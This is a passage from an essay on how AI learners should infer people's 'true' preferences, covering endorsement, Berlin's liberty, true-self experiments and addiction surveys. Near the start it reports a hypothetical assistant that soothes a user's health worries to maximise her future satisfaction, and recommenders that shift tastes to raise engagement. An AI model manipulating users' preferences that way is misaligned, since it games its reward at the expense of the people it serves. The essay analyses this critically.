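A third kind of instability arises when a learner changes the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and help her order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She would then end up content and approve of what it did, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

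In the usual description of a learner's task, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed function scores the results. Their model also lets an action change θ, the person's state of mind, and each θ has its own scoring function. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best under every θ the person could reach. A designer then has to decide which θ's scores should count.

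Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video app can steer a person towards light or heavy use for a year. The person currently scores a month of heavy use at 2 and a month of light use at 6. After one month of heavy use, their scores change to 9 for heavy use and 3 for light use. If the app leaves them alone, they will continue light use and their tastes won't change. Over twelve months, the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results.

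| Rule | Whose scores count | Plan it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are each month | Heavy use, by 101 to 72 |
| Final | The person at the end of the year | Heavy use, by 108 to 72 |
| Initial | The person at the start | Light use, by 72 to 24 |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the app's influence | Light use, by 72 to 24 |
| Constrained real-time | The person each month, but the app may not alter their preferences | Light use, the only plan allowed |
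| Myopic | The person now, one month at a time | Light use, by 6 to 2 |
| Privileged | Whichever self the designer chooses | Depends on the designer |
| Better by every self | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as being left alone | Light use, because the present self objects to heavy use |

In the real-time total, heavy use scores 2 in the first month and 9 in each of the other eleven. Its total is lower than the alternative's over two months (11 against 12) but higher over three (20 against 18), so a learner that looks further ahead has more reason to change the person. Looking further ahead can also help. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait attracts users at first but destroys their trust later, so only a short-sighted recommender would choose it.

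Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement resemble the real-time rule, while chatbots trained on people's judgements of finished answers resemble the final rule. Both rules assume that a score of 9 means the same from the later self as from the earlier one, but the later self might simply score more generously.

Most of the rules select light use, but only because the person started as a light user. A rule that protects people from new influence also preserves the effects of earlier influence. Suppose another app had already made the person a heavy user, that they would stay one if left alone, and that a month of light use would change them back. Every rule would then select heavy use unless the designer chose to privilege the lighter user's preferences. The initial rule, for example, would favour heavy use by 108 to 36.

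The initial rule can fail in the opposite way too. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry. Once he was a poet he would hate it, but the assistant would keep encouraging him because of an ambition he no longer had.

The rule that every self must approve avoids this kind of harm, because each self has to be at least as well off as if the learner had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues, who propose this rule, admit that in many situations it allows the learner only to do nothing, as in the example of the app, where the learner would have to leave the person alone.

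We also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is good. If the options were daily cello practice and playing now and then, instead of heavy and light use of the app, a beginner might score daily practice at 2 and, after a few months of it, at 9. Few people would think that a teacher who encouraged this had corrupted the pupil. The paper makes the same point by retelling one of its own examples with a different story and the same mathematics.

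The scores also don't distinguish a heavy user who gives the app 9 and wishes they didn't from one who gives it 9 and is happy about it. Carroll and colleagues say their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and they suggest letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another. In the example, the person could then object to becoming a heavy user as well as to a month of heavy use.

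### Endorsement after the fact

Kanwal and Tran take up that suggestion. Their learner aims at a person's well-being over time, but may choose only among courses of events that meet certain conditions. One of these is reflective endorsement, which they define by the person's preferences at the end of the period:

dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the final preferences ≤ a set tolerance

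Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. Someone who regrets spending a year on an app, for example, would count as highly dissatisfied.

In the invented case, both plans meet the no-regret condition. After a year of heavy use, the person scores heavy use at 9 and light use at 3. After a year of light use, they score light use at 6 and heavy use at 2. They have nothing to regret in either case, so a learner that estimates well-being from monthly scores can select heavy use, by 101 to 72. The condition excludes changes that people come to regret, but it allows changes that also remove the capacity for regret. People tend to accept outcomes they can't reverse, which makes their later contentment even less informative.

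Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a longer window. If the person's view in the first month also counted, heavy use would produce a dissatisfaction of 4, the difference between 6 and 2. A strict tolerance would then exclude heavy use, but it would also exclude the cello lessons.

They also propose limiting how far the learner may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been, both at any one time and in total. Suppose we measure this distance only by the score for heavy use. If the limit at any one time is 3, the app can raise the score from 2 to at most 5. A year of heavy use is then worth at most 2 + 11 × 5 = 57, less than the 72 for light use, so the app no longer gains by changing the person. If the limit is 5, the score can rise to 7 and the total to 79, so the app does gain by changing the person. To set the limit, the designer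 therefore needs to know roughly how much the app could gain from influence.

Such a limit applies equally to helpful changes. A programme that brought a heavy user's score back down from 9 to 2, a change of 7, would break either limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is inadequate for addiction, where preserving someone's agency may require an intervention. They suggest other comparisons for other settings, such as a human tutor in education. For an app that helps people stop smoking, the comparison might be a good counsellor, but the designer would then have to say what makes a counsellor good.

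A judgement of this kind is hard to avoid. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an online post, looks for a principled line between counsel and manipulation and does not find one. One test compares people with how they would have been had the AI done nothing. By that test, telling a smoker a plain fact about nicotine can count as interference, since it may change what they want. A second test is whether the AI is moving people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. The post describes this as more promising, but it requires us to know which conditions are good, which was Carlsmith's question. A third idea is that the AI should have no aim for what people end up wanting. However, a system can't explain a difficult idea well unless it aims for the listener to understand, and what people understand affects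 what they want.

### Keeping options open and treating endorsement as evidence

Kanwal and Tran want a learner that is uncertain what someone would endorse to preserve that person's ability to shape their own future. This works well where one choice is easier to reverse than the other. A person who uses the app lightly can nearly always start using it more, but if heavy use creates a craving, cutting back may be much harder. The learner therefore has a reason to lean towards light use without first determining which self is right.

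The number of options is a poor measure of control. A packet of cigarettes in the cupboard gives a reluctant smoker one more option but makes it harder to spend a quiet evening without smoking. For the same reason, the sophisticated planner in Evans and colleagues' example takes the longer route to avoid the doughnuts. A learner should count only the options the person could really carry out, and to identify them it needs some information about the person's temptations. Some good things, such as parenthood and celibacy, also require people to close off options. A learner that always steered people away from commitments would be imposing its own preference about how they should live. Keeping options open is most useful for gaining time, and someone should decide how much time is enough.

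A different reply treats endorsement as evidence of a true preference rather than as its definition. Under the definition, the person who has come to love heavy use truly prefers it, however that came about. As evidence, their approval can be strong or weak depending on its cause. Suppose that heavy use makes 90% of people approve of it, whether or not it suits them. Their approval then doesn't change the odds that it suits them. Suppose also that before they started, 80% of those whom it would suit liked the idea after some thought, compared with 20% of the others. If the odds that heavy use would suit someone were even to begin with, learning that they liked the idea beforehand raises those odds to 4:1.

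This also makes sense of the experiments. A learner can discount an opinion someone formed while listing reasons for liking a poster, or one about next week's craving formed just after a dose, without concluding that the person's true preference changed twice in a month. One reader of Carlsmith's argument similarly called idealization a useful rule of thumb for what is good but not a workable definition. He suggested that we improve ourselves in small steps, each of which we could approve before taking the next.

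The reply that endorsement is only evidence of a true preference keeps most of the practice of asking people what they approve of, but gives up the claim that their approval makes a preference true. It is also hard to say what endorsement is evidence of. If it is evidence of what is good for the person, then a theory of well-being sets the standard for true preference, and endorsement is only a way of finding out what meets it. If it is evidence of what the person would endorse under better conditions, someone still has to choose those conditions.

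Carlsmith answers that there may be nothing further to discover. He treats his possible idealized selves as advisers, some wiser than others, and thinks he must decide which of them to listen to. A friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend would be free to reject that self and the procedure that led to it. On this view, a learner can't find out what the unreflective smoker would endorse, because the smoker has not yet made the choice that would settle it. The learner can describe life with and without cigarettes, pass on what other smokers and ex-smokers say, and ask the smoker. Asking may help create the preference the learner was trying to find, so how the learner phrases the question matters a good deal.

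## Whose judgement the standard follows

A learner that serves what people endorse will sometimes refuse what they ask for. Critics call this elitist, but mean different things by it. Some fear that the endorsement standard gives experts and officials an excuse to overrule people. Others suspect that anyone who tries to judge what a person endorses will mistake their own values for that person's. Some economists object that the search for true preferences assumes a perfectly rational self that nobody has. The standard may also favour people who are good at reflecting and explaining themselves.

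### Overruling people in their own name

The political objection goes back to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which distinguished negative liberty, or freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, or being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the difference with a driver who turns towards a tobacconist's shop. Nobody forces the driver to turn, so the driver has negative liberty. But the driver is addicted to cigarettes, would rather be rid of the craving, and will miss an important appointment because of the detour, and so lacks positive liberty.

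Berlin thought that positive liberty could become an excuse for tyranny. People who try to master their passions start to speak of a higher self that does the mastering. Others then claim to know what this higher self wants. They say that the person already wants it, even if the person denies it, and is still free when forced to comply. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

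He accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he rejects the pretence that this isn't coercion. On his view, a device that locks the cigarette cupboard might be justified, but its maker can't say that a smoker who is pulling at the handle has chosen to keep it locked.

A defender of the endorsement standard can reply that the endorsement is the person's own. When the reluctant smoker asks a friend to keep the packet, nobody is inventing a higher self. This reply is good for actual endorsement but weaker for idealized endorsement, because Berlin's description of the impersonation closely fits Harsanyi's definition of true preferences. Railton is more careful, because his definition does not imply that the smoker already wants what the better-informed self would recommend.

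Much of the trouble comes from calling a preference "true", which makes the claim hard for the person to dispute. If an assistant tells a smoker, "You don't really want these cigarettes," it can dismiss any protest as a product of the craving. The smoker can argue with a prediction such as "You would probably be glad tomorrow if I didn't order these." Designers who rely on idealized endorsement could describe it as a prediction without losing anything.

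The objection would stand even if the device could predict with certainty that the smoker would approve tomorrow, because it would still be using force tonight. Whether it may do so depends partly on whether the smoker installed it for this purpose and can remove it. Berlin's warning therefore limits who may act on the standard and how, but it doesn't refute the claim that people's endorsed preferences are their true ones.

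Berlin also warns that the "real" self may grow into something larger than the person, such as a church or a state, whose will then overrides its members. Software that pools data from many users can do this on a small scale. Suppose 80% of the smokers an assistant has asked reject their craving, so it sets p at 0.8 for everyone it hasn't asked. Under the earlier rule for restocking, it will withhold cigarettes from all of them unless withholding something a person values is more than four times as harmful as feeding a craving they reject. One in five of them may not reject the craving, and they would lose their cigarettes because of what other people said. The assistant can avoid much of this by asking each smoker.

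### Seeing one's own values in other people

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to attribute someone's behaviour to their true self when they themselves think the behaviour is good. In the first experiment, 130 participants read about individuals who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way. For example, someone who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treated them with respect, or the reverse. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self (the deepest, most essential part of them), a surface self learned from society, or neither. They attributed improvements to the true self more often than they did changes for the worse.

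Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans and found a smaller but clear effect. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four improvements to the true self, and 2.1 of four changes for the worse. The difference was large for alcoholism, where about 65% saw the true self in a change for the better and 35% in a change for the worse. But when the person was a boss, participants saw the true self more often in the change for the worse.

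In the second experiment, Newman and colleagues used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. In Lee and Feldman's version, which again gives the more precise estimate, liberals gave an average of 6.1 on a nine-point scale to changes that fitted liberal values, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and 4.9 to changes that fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave the same two kinds of change 5.6 and 6.6 respectively. Both groups read about the same people, so the difference came from the readers.

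A third experiment is the most relevant to endorsement, because the man in it rejects one of his own desires. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues describe it in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*. Participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to see his true self in the desire, and conservatives in the belief. Many liberals therefore identified him with the desire he rejected. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this experiment, partly because American attitudes to religion are changing quickly, so this result rests on less evidence than the other two.

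The tendency to see the true self as good seems to be widespread. De Freitas and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of humanity located the true self in good behaviour as much as anyone else did, even though they made gloomier predictions about how others would behave. The researchers had expected that these people might see less good in the true self. The study also found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

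Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses these findings to challenge the intuition behind Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. But if Sandra were instead repelled by heroin and wished she weren't, because her friends all use it, few people would say that the aversion is not part of her true self. Knobe concludes that people exclude the craving from her true self because they think heroin is bad, not because she wishes she didn't have it.

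Knobe also suggests a case in which observers have no moral stake. A student is drawn to one university subject and reads about it late into the night, but on reflection always concludes that she should study another. He says that most people see her true self in the unreflective desire. Other research partly supports him. In the five experiments in *Deciding to be authentic*, people associated intuitive choices with authenticity and recommended intuition more in some areas of life than in others. There is some evidence that people in East Asian cultures lean towards deliberation instead.

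In one experiment in the supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 1,199 people read about conflicts between someone's gut and their head, and judged whether the person authentically preferred to do a certain thing. Whether the gut or the head favoured the action had a small effect on their judgements (0.18 standard deviations), while whether the action was bad had a much larger one (0.91). In a case about taking a drug, when careful thought favoured taking it, 58% of participants said the true preference lay in the gut and 21% said the head. When the gut favoured taking it, only 35% chose the gut and 46% chose the head. Yet when the researchers asked another 200 people in general terms what reveals a person's authentic preference in moral decisions, 56% said intuition, 30% deliberation, and only 11.5% whatever is good or right. People's own values seem to affect these judgements more than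 they realize.

These results weaken one argument for the endorsement standard. If readers side with the unwilling addict because they disapprove of heroin, their agreement is not evidence that second-order volitions have authority. But the results concern how people use the idea of a true self, which may not settle which of a person's wishes someone acting on their behalf should follow. A tutor could agree that the student's heart is in the first subject and still help her enrol in the second, because that is what she decided. Watson's and Bratman's arguments about values and policies also don't depend on how readers feel about heroin.

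The problem is more serious for a learner trained on human judgements. Suppose a company shows raters the records of many smokers and asks what each one truly wants. If the raters answer "to quit" for 65% of the reluctant smokers and 65% of the contented ones, their answers don't distinguish the two groups. Hiring more raters would only measure the raters' own opinion of smoking more precisely. According to *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), moral views also influence judgements about what a person values and whether they have shown weakness of will. A designer would need both kinds of judgement to build a bias model.

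Using a language model as the judge, as Horter and colleagues did, may not help. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports that people prefer advice from someone who reasons slowly to advice from an equally accurate person who relies on intuition, and that language models show almost the same preference. Models could easily pick up people's assumptions about the true self too.

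A company could check for this by showing raters the same record twice, with the smoker rejecting the habit in one version and approving of it in the other. If the raters answer "to quit" both times, they are reporting their own view of smoking. Correcting the answers by a fixed amount would be harder, because observers also have an opposite tendency. *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me* found that, after allowing for how positive the behaviour was, people considered impulsive actions more authentic than self-controlled ones, especially in others. A rater might therefore treat either the wish to quit or the midnight cigarette as the expression of the "real" smoker.

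The smokers' own answers are better evidence, but they are biased too. In the study of gut and head, participants were even less willing to call bad behaviour an authentic preference when they imagined themselves, rather than someone else, in the situation.

### The rational agent inside

Economists have had a similar debate about preference purification, the attempt to work out what people would prefer if they didn't make mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. Those who chose between the mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Those who were given the mug and then had the chance to sell it wanted $7.12. Both groups were offered the same outcomes, so it seems irrational to value the mug so differently, but that doesn't show which price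 is the mistake.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the nudge, face the same difficulty. A nudge is a change in how options are presented, such as moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria counter. They say that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and that people often choose badly because they lack attention, information, reasoning ability or self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that this assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of psychological quirks. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent, and that better reasoning would not always make preferences consistent, because someone could reason perfectly and still care more about a mug once it was theirs.

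Infante and colleagues allow that some mistakes are clear. If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who chooses the more expensive supplier has presumably made a mistake, since almost everyone would rather pay less. But people don't agree in the same way on whether they would rather have an apple or a chocolate bar.

Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that purification needs no inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges and regrets them immediately afterwards. Her concern, her regret and the known effects of sugar are enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues argued in their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, that even this example makes sense only if there is an inner agent, according to Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022).

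Beck tries to end the stalemate by defining a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. Beck compares this to tidying a room, whereas finding the inner agent would require peeling away layers. In Hausman's example, the woman intends to stay healthy and believes both that this means choosing the fruit and that the choice is up to her. To be consistent, she must then intend to choose the fruit.

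But she could also become consistent by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Either way she has to change one intention, so the definition doesn't determine which version of her to follow. Beck breaks the tie with widely shared views about welfare, which favour the fruit because health is usually good for people. This lets other people's judgement decide, though only in a tie. If a woman's attitudes were already consistent and she still preferred cake, Beck would take her preference as better evidence of what was good for her than the general truth about health.

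A second-order volition can sometimes break a tie that consistency alone leaves unresolved, without outside help. Suppose the woman also wants not to be moved by her craving for cake. To side with the cake, she would now have to give up both this volition and her concern for health, while siding with the fruit would still take only one change. Counting attitudes is crude, though, and Beck leaves open how much weight each should have.

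The criticism is strongest against theories that promise a complete set of corrected preferences, as Harsanyi's does. Frankfurt's theory requires only that a person have an attitude to a particular desire, and a person can hate a craving without having an inner rational agent. Most people probably have no such attitude to their valuation of a mug. In that case, a learner should accept that the standard gives no answer and not invent one. So the economists' objection reduces the number of choices the standard can settle, but the reluctant smoker's choice is still among them.

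### Whether people regard indulgence as failure

Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves" implies that people who eat cake regard it as a lapse, which researchers can check. Robert Sugden questioned this in "Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?" (2017). A person can care about their health and still knowingly choose the cake, without considering the choice a failure. An economist who calls it a failure of self-control may only be expressing their own preference for fruit.

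Sunstein answered in "'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'" (2018) by separating three kinds of cases. Some people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it, as directions help a traveller. Others have a self-control problem and would welcome help with it. Still others would be content with whichever outcome the nudge produced. To show that the second group is large, he cited a small online survey asking whether people had any self-control problem, large or small, such as eating too much or saving too little. About 70% agreed, though only 15% agreed strongly.

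The survey shows that most people don't think their self-control is perfect, but not that they regard any particular slice of cake as a lapse or want a cafeteria to do something about it. Cheng and colleagues' participants had at least seen records of their own behaviour before they judged it. Sunstein also concedes a good deal to Sugden by including his third group. If customers would be happy with either the fruit or the cake, the cafeteria can't use their judgement to decide which to put in front.

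In *True to which self?*, a series of 11 studies with 3,264 participants, the more people relied on reason rather than feelings to make decisions, the more satisfied they were with having resisted temptation. A learner that always counted restraint as success would therefore suit people who rely on reason more than it suits people who rely on feelings. The endorsement standard can avoid this bias, because both groups can have considered views about their habits. But a designer who trusts reason may well introduce it by assuming that people would always endorse the more disciplined option.

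### Huckleberry Finn and the value of unendorsed desires

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. On the way he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for his weakness.

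Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use this example in "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999) against theories that identify people with their reflective judgements. On those theories, Huck's loyalty to Jim looks like the unwilling addict's craving, an impulse that defeats what he really stands for. Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves credit for it. On their account, credit depends on how deeply a desire is integrated with the rest of a person's character, and Huck's loyalty fits with much else that he feels and does, whether or not he approves of it.

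If an assistant asked Huck that evening what he endorsed, he might say he wanted the courage to turn Jim in next time. The assistant should refuse to help with that. A defender of the standard could say that this is a moral limit on what the assistant should do, like refusing to serve the balcony smoker's spite, and that Huck's true preference is still to report Jim. This answer is consistent but hard to believe, because Huck's loyalty seems more his own than the rules he has picked up from the adults around him.

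Watson might agree, and treat those rules as a relic of Huck's upbringing. Other theorists could say that Huck would endorse his loyalty if he reflected under better conditions. It is easy to be confident about this because we know slavery was wrong, but a slaveholder would have been just as confident that a wiser Huck would obey his conscience. The theorists and the slaveholder would both be doing what Newman and colleagues' participants did, which was to treat the part of a person they approved of as that person's true self.

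The novel gives some independent but mixed evidence. Later, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is. Then he remembers in detail how kind Jim has been to him and tears the letter up, saying, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." Vivid reflection changes what he does but not what he thinks is right. He may now endorse his loyalty by Frankfurt's definition, since he has committed himself to acting on it, but he may not by Gary Watson's, since he still thinks he is doing wrong.

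Huck can give reasons for reporting Jim because everyone around him has taught him those reasons, but he has only a feeling he can't defend in favour of helping Jim. The students who chose humorous posters after listing their reasons had a milder form of the same problem. An interview about what someone endorses will tend to favour whatever they can put into words, which gives an advantage to people with more education or more practice in talking about themselves.

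A learner could compensate by also considering how a desire fits with the rest of a person's life. Willingness to make sacrifices for a desire isn't enough evidence that it is a true preference, because addicts make sacrifices for drugs too. But Huck's loyalty is tied to his friendship with Jim and his dislike of seeing people hurt, while the reluctant smoker's craving may be tied to little except cigarettes. This is a real objection to defining true preferences as the ones people endorse. A desire can belong to someone who rejects it, so lack of endorsement alone can't show that it isn't a true preference.

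### Those who do not reflect

On Frankfurt's theory, very young children and animals have no second-order volitions. If a true preference is one that its holder endorses, then a baby has no true preference for being fed, and a dog has none for being let off the lead. Few people would accept this, and a preference-learning system in a baby monitor or an automatic pet feeder could not use this standard.

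Idealization does not help much. A dog that was fully informed and rational would hardly be the same kind of creature, and any good advice it gave about what dogs should want would depend on facts about their bodies and pleasures, which a vet could use directly. Asking what a child will approve of as an adult has another problem, since the answer depends on how the child is brought up.

Infante and colleagues give a better description of what a good carer does. A parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats is overruling the child's wish for the sake of the child's health, not correcting a mistake. The child really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, and the wish makes sense given every reason the child can understand. Berlin would presumably prefer this description to the claim that the child secretly wants vegetables. The same approach suits animals, whose carers can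 use evidence of pleasure and distress, such as lip-licking in rats.

Carers should be more cautious with people who have severe cognitive disabilities, because someone who can't describe their attitudes may still have them. Some people may show their attitudes through what they resist or return to. In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the ability to work out how to pursue them. Someone else may then have to do the planning, but the values can still be the person's own.

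The United Nations committee on the rights of people with disabilities went further in 2014, saying that if nobody can establish what a person wants, even after serious efforts, decisions should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than a judgement of their best interests. This protects people from carers who think they know better. But an interpretation is also an observer's guess, and the experiments on the true self suggest that a carer may sincerely mistake their own values for the person's. It would be sensible to consult several people who know the person well and disagree with one another, and to keep watching how the person responds.

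Some people will have no discernible view of their own desires, and infants and most animals probably have none at all. Endorsement therefore can't be a requirement for true preference in everyone who has preferences. The standard can still apply to people who reflect on their desires, but a learner that serves anyone else also needs an account of what is good for those others.

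## People who endorse their addictions and habits

Under the endorsement standard, a learner should keep supplying cigarettes to a smoker who is content to smoke. Surveys suggest that such smokers are a small minority. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, reports that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. It also reports that 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. In Great Britain, 56.2% of smokers intended to quit in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics report *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025). Intending to quit is a stricter test than wanting to, because someone who has failed several times may still want to quit without planning another attempt.

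Even more smokers wish they had never started. Fong and colleagues (2004), in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, telephoned over 8,000 smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90% agreed they would not have started if they had to do it over again. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, asked 1,331 American smokers a more neutral question, whether they would start again, and let them answer "don't know". 71.5% said no, about 21% didn't know, and about 8% said yes.

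People can regret acquiring a desire without rejecting the desire itself. Someone might wish they had never developed a taste for expensive wine and still enjoy every glass without reservation. In Nayak and colleagues' survey, 13.4% of smokers had no desire to quit, while 8% would start again. At least one smoker in twenty therefore had no desire to quit but did not say they would start again.

The smoker closest to Frankfurt's willing addict, who approves of his own craving, would be one who feels no regret and knows they are addicted. Of the smokers without regret, 24.5% considered themselves very addicted. They make up about 2% of all smokers, which would be more than half a million people in a population of 28.8 million smokers.

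### Not wanting treatment

People with other addictions look far more contented at first sight. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026) estimates from a survey of more than 60,000 people that 44.6 million Americans aged 12 or older had an alcohol or drug use disorder in 2025. Among adults with a disorder who received no treatment, 34.9 million (94.5%) neither sought it nor thought they should get it, according to Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders*.

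People can believe they don't need treatment and still not endorse their addiction. Among the American smokers who tried to quit, 61.7% used neither counselling nor medication, even though they plainly did not endorse smoking. Many people with a drug or alcohol disorder may also be right that they don't need professional help, since 54.1% of the disorders were mild and only 22.5% were severe.

SAMHSA asked why people went without treatment, but it asked only the adults who thought they needed it, about two million people, and not the other 34.9 million. Of those asked, 82.5% thought they should have been able to handle the problem on their own, and 68.4% were not ready to stop or cut back. The first answer suggests someone who wants to change, but the second could come from someone who loves drinking or from someone who hates it and is frightened of a week without it.

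Some of the 34.9 million adults who met the criteria for a disorder in 2025 and went without treatment don't think they have ever had a problem. Only 30.6 million American adults said they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs, so this group includes at least 4 million people. The true number is probably much larger, because 22.3 million of those 30.6 million considered themselves recovered or in recovery. People who don't think they have ever had a problem may have no view about their craving because they haven't recognized it as a craving.

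Research on denial helps explain how this can happen. In "Denial in Addiction" (2016), the philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that people often keep using a drug despite its harm because they don't fully know the drug is the cause. The knowledge would be painful, and the facts are often easy to explain away. A drinker can blame a lost job on the boss and a bad liver on family history. Nayak and colleagues describe similar reasoning among smokers, who tell themselves that smoking relieves stress or that non-smokers get lung cancer too.

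People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. In "Impaired Insight in Cocaine Addiction" (2010), Moeller and colleagues had people choose which kinds of picture to look at and then say which kind they had chosen most. Cocaine users who had taken the drug recently were worse at identifying their most frequent choice than people without an addiction, and they chose the most pictures of cocaine.

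Approval that depends on denial fails every idealized version of the standard, since all of them require the person to know the facts. But anyone who disagrees can be accused of being in denial, so a learner needs a way to test whether the accusation is wrong. It could show the drinker their liver results and a chart of the days they missed at work, as Cheng and colleagues showed people their own messages to chatbots, and ask again a few weeks later. Someone who understands the results and still says that the drinking is worth it is a willing addict rather than a person in denial, and more information will not change that.

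### What a willing addict's approval expresses

In *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), Sripada defends Frankfurt's view that the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug and the unwilling addict is not. Neither addict can control his drug use, so anyone who thinks responsibility depends on control has to treat them alike. Sripada thinks the difference is that only the willing addict's drug use expresses his self.

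This requires an account of the self. Sripada had offered one in an earlier paper, and McConnell explains it in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* On this account, a person's self consists of their cares. Someone who cares about a thing is moved to pursue it for its own sake, and the thought of giving it up feels like a loss, even if they decide they ought to. They are also disposed to judge it good, and their emotions depend on how it fares, as a parent's happiness rises and falls with a child's. The willing addict cares about being high in this sense. The unwilling addict has the craving without this kind of care, and the craving opposes everything he does care about.

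McConnell objects that real people who are struggling to recover often also care about being high. He quotes one user interviewed by Kennett, Matthews and Snoek: "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it." Another called two years on heroin among the best of their life. Sripada's theory implies that if such a person relapses, they have expressed part of themselves and are responsible for the relapse, much like someone who gives in to vanity or sloth. McConnell finds this hard to accept, given how miserable a life of repeated relapse can be.

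That objection is about blame, which a learner doesn't need to assign. But the same cases are a problem for the endorsement standard. Sripada describes the self as a mosaic whose parts can conflict. The user who loves heroin and hates what comes with it might have a true preference for the high and another for a life without it. The standard was supposed to identify which desire has authority, but here there is good reason to count both as the person's own. A learner would be wrong to report only the respectable one. It might do better to look for ways to avoid what the user hates, such as arrest, infection and an unpredictable dose, before concluding that the user wants to give up the drug.

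McConnell suggests a few ways Sripada could respond. One is that someone who cares about being high at some times and completely repudiates it at others is less responsible than someone who never wavers. A learner could similarly give more weight to approval that lasts. The willing addict's approval would then count heavily, because he never wavers.

### Ordinary pleasures and the value of drugs

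Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue in "A Liberal Account of Addiction" (2010) that addictive desires are strong desires for pleasure, of the same kind as hunger or sexual desire. These appetites are urgent, return at regular intervals and go away for a while once satisfied. People can develop them for sugar or gambling as well as for heroin.

Foddy and Savulescu argue against two popular explanations of addiction, that a disease compels people to take the drug and that people take it because their willpower has failed. They think the evidence for compulsion is weak, since addicts respond to incentives. They suspect that observers infer a lack of self-control from their own disapproval, since people don't usually attribute weak willpower to someone who risks their life climbing mountains every weekend. They conclude that we should presume an addict is acting autonomously until we have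 evidence to the contrary.

The presumption that addictive desires are ordinary appetites for pleasure works well as a rule about the burden of proof, because it protects the contented smoker. A shopping assistant that would never ask someone to justify buying a cake should not ask them to justify buying cigarettes. The presumption is less convincing as a description of what moves people. Robinson and Berridge's findings suggest that a craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same, which a theory that addicts simply pursue pleasure does not predict. The presumption also rightly gives way when a reluctant smoker has asked a friend to keep the packet, since people can want to be rid of even an ordinary appetite.

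More than half of American smokers tried to quit in a single year. Foddy and Savulescu might argue that smokers say they want to quit because it sounds respectable. That is surely true of some, but it can't explain why so many tried.

Owen Flanagan gives much more weight to what addicted people say against their addictions. In "The Shame of Addiction" (2013), he describes addicted people as failing by their own standards, both to control their use and to live the kind of life they think good, and as ashamed of both failures. His book *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?* (2025) draws partly on his own years of addiction to alcohol and sedatives. If Flanagan is right about the typical case, the endorsement standard usually matches the answer addicted people themselves would give. His account fits the willing addict badly, though, because a person who is delighted with the drug has not failed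 by any standard of their own.

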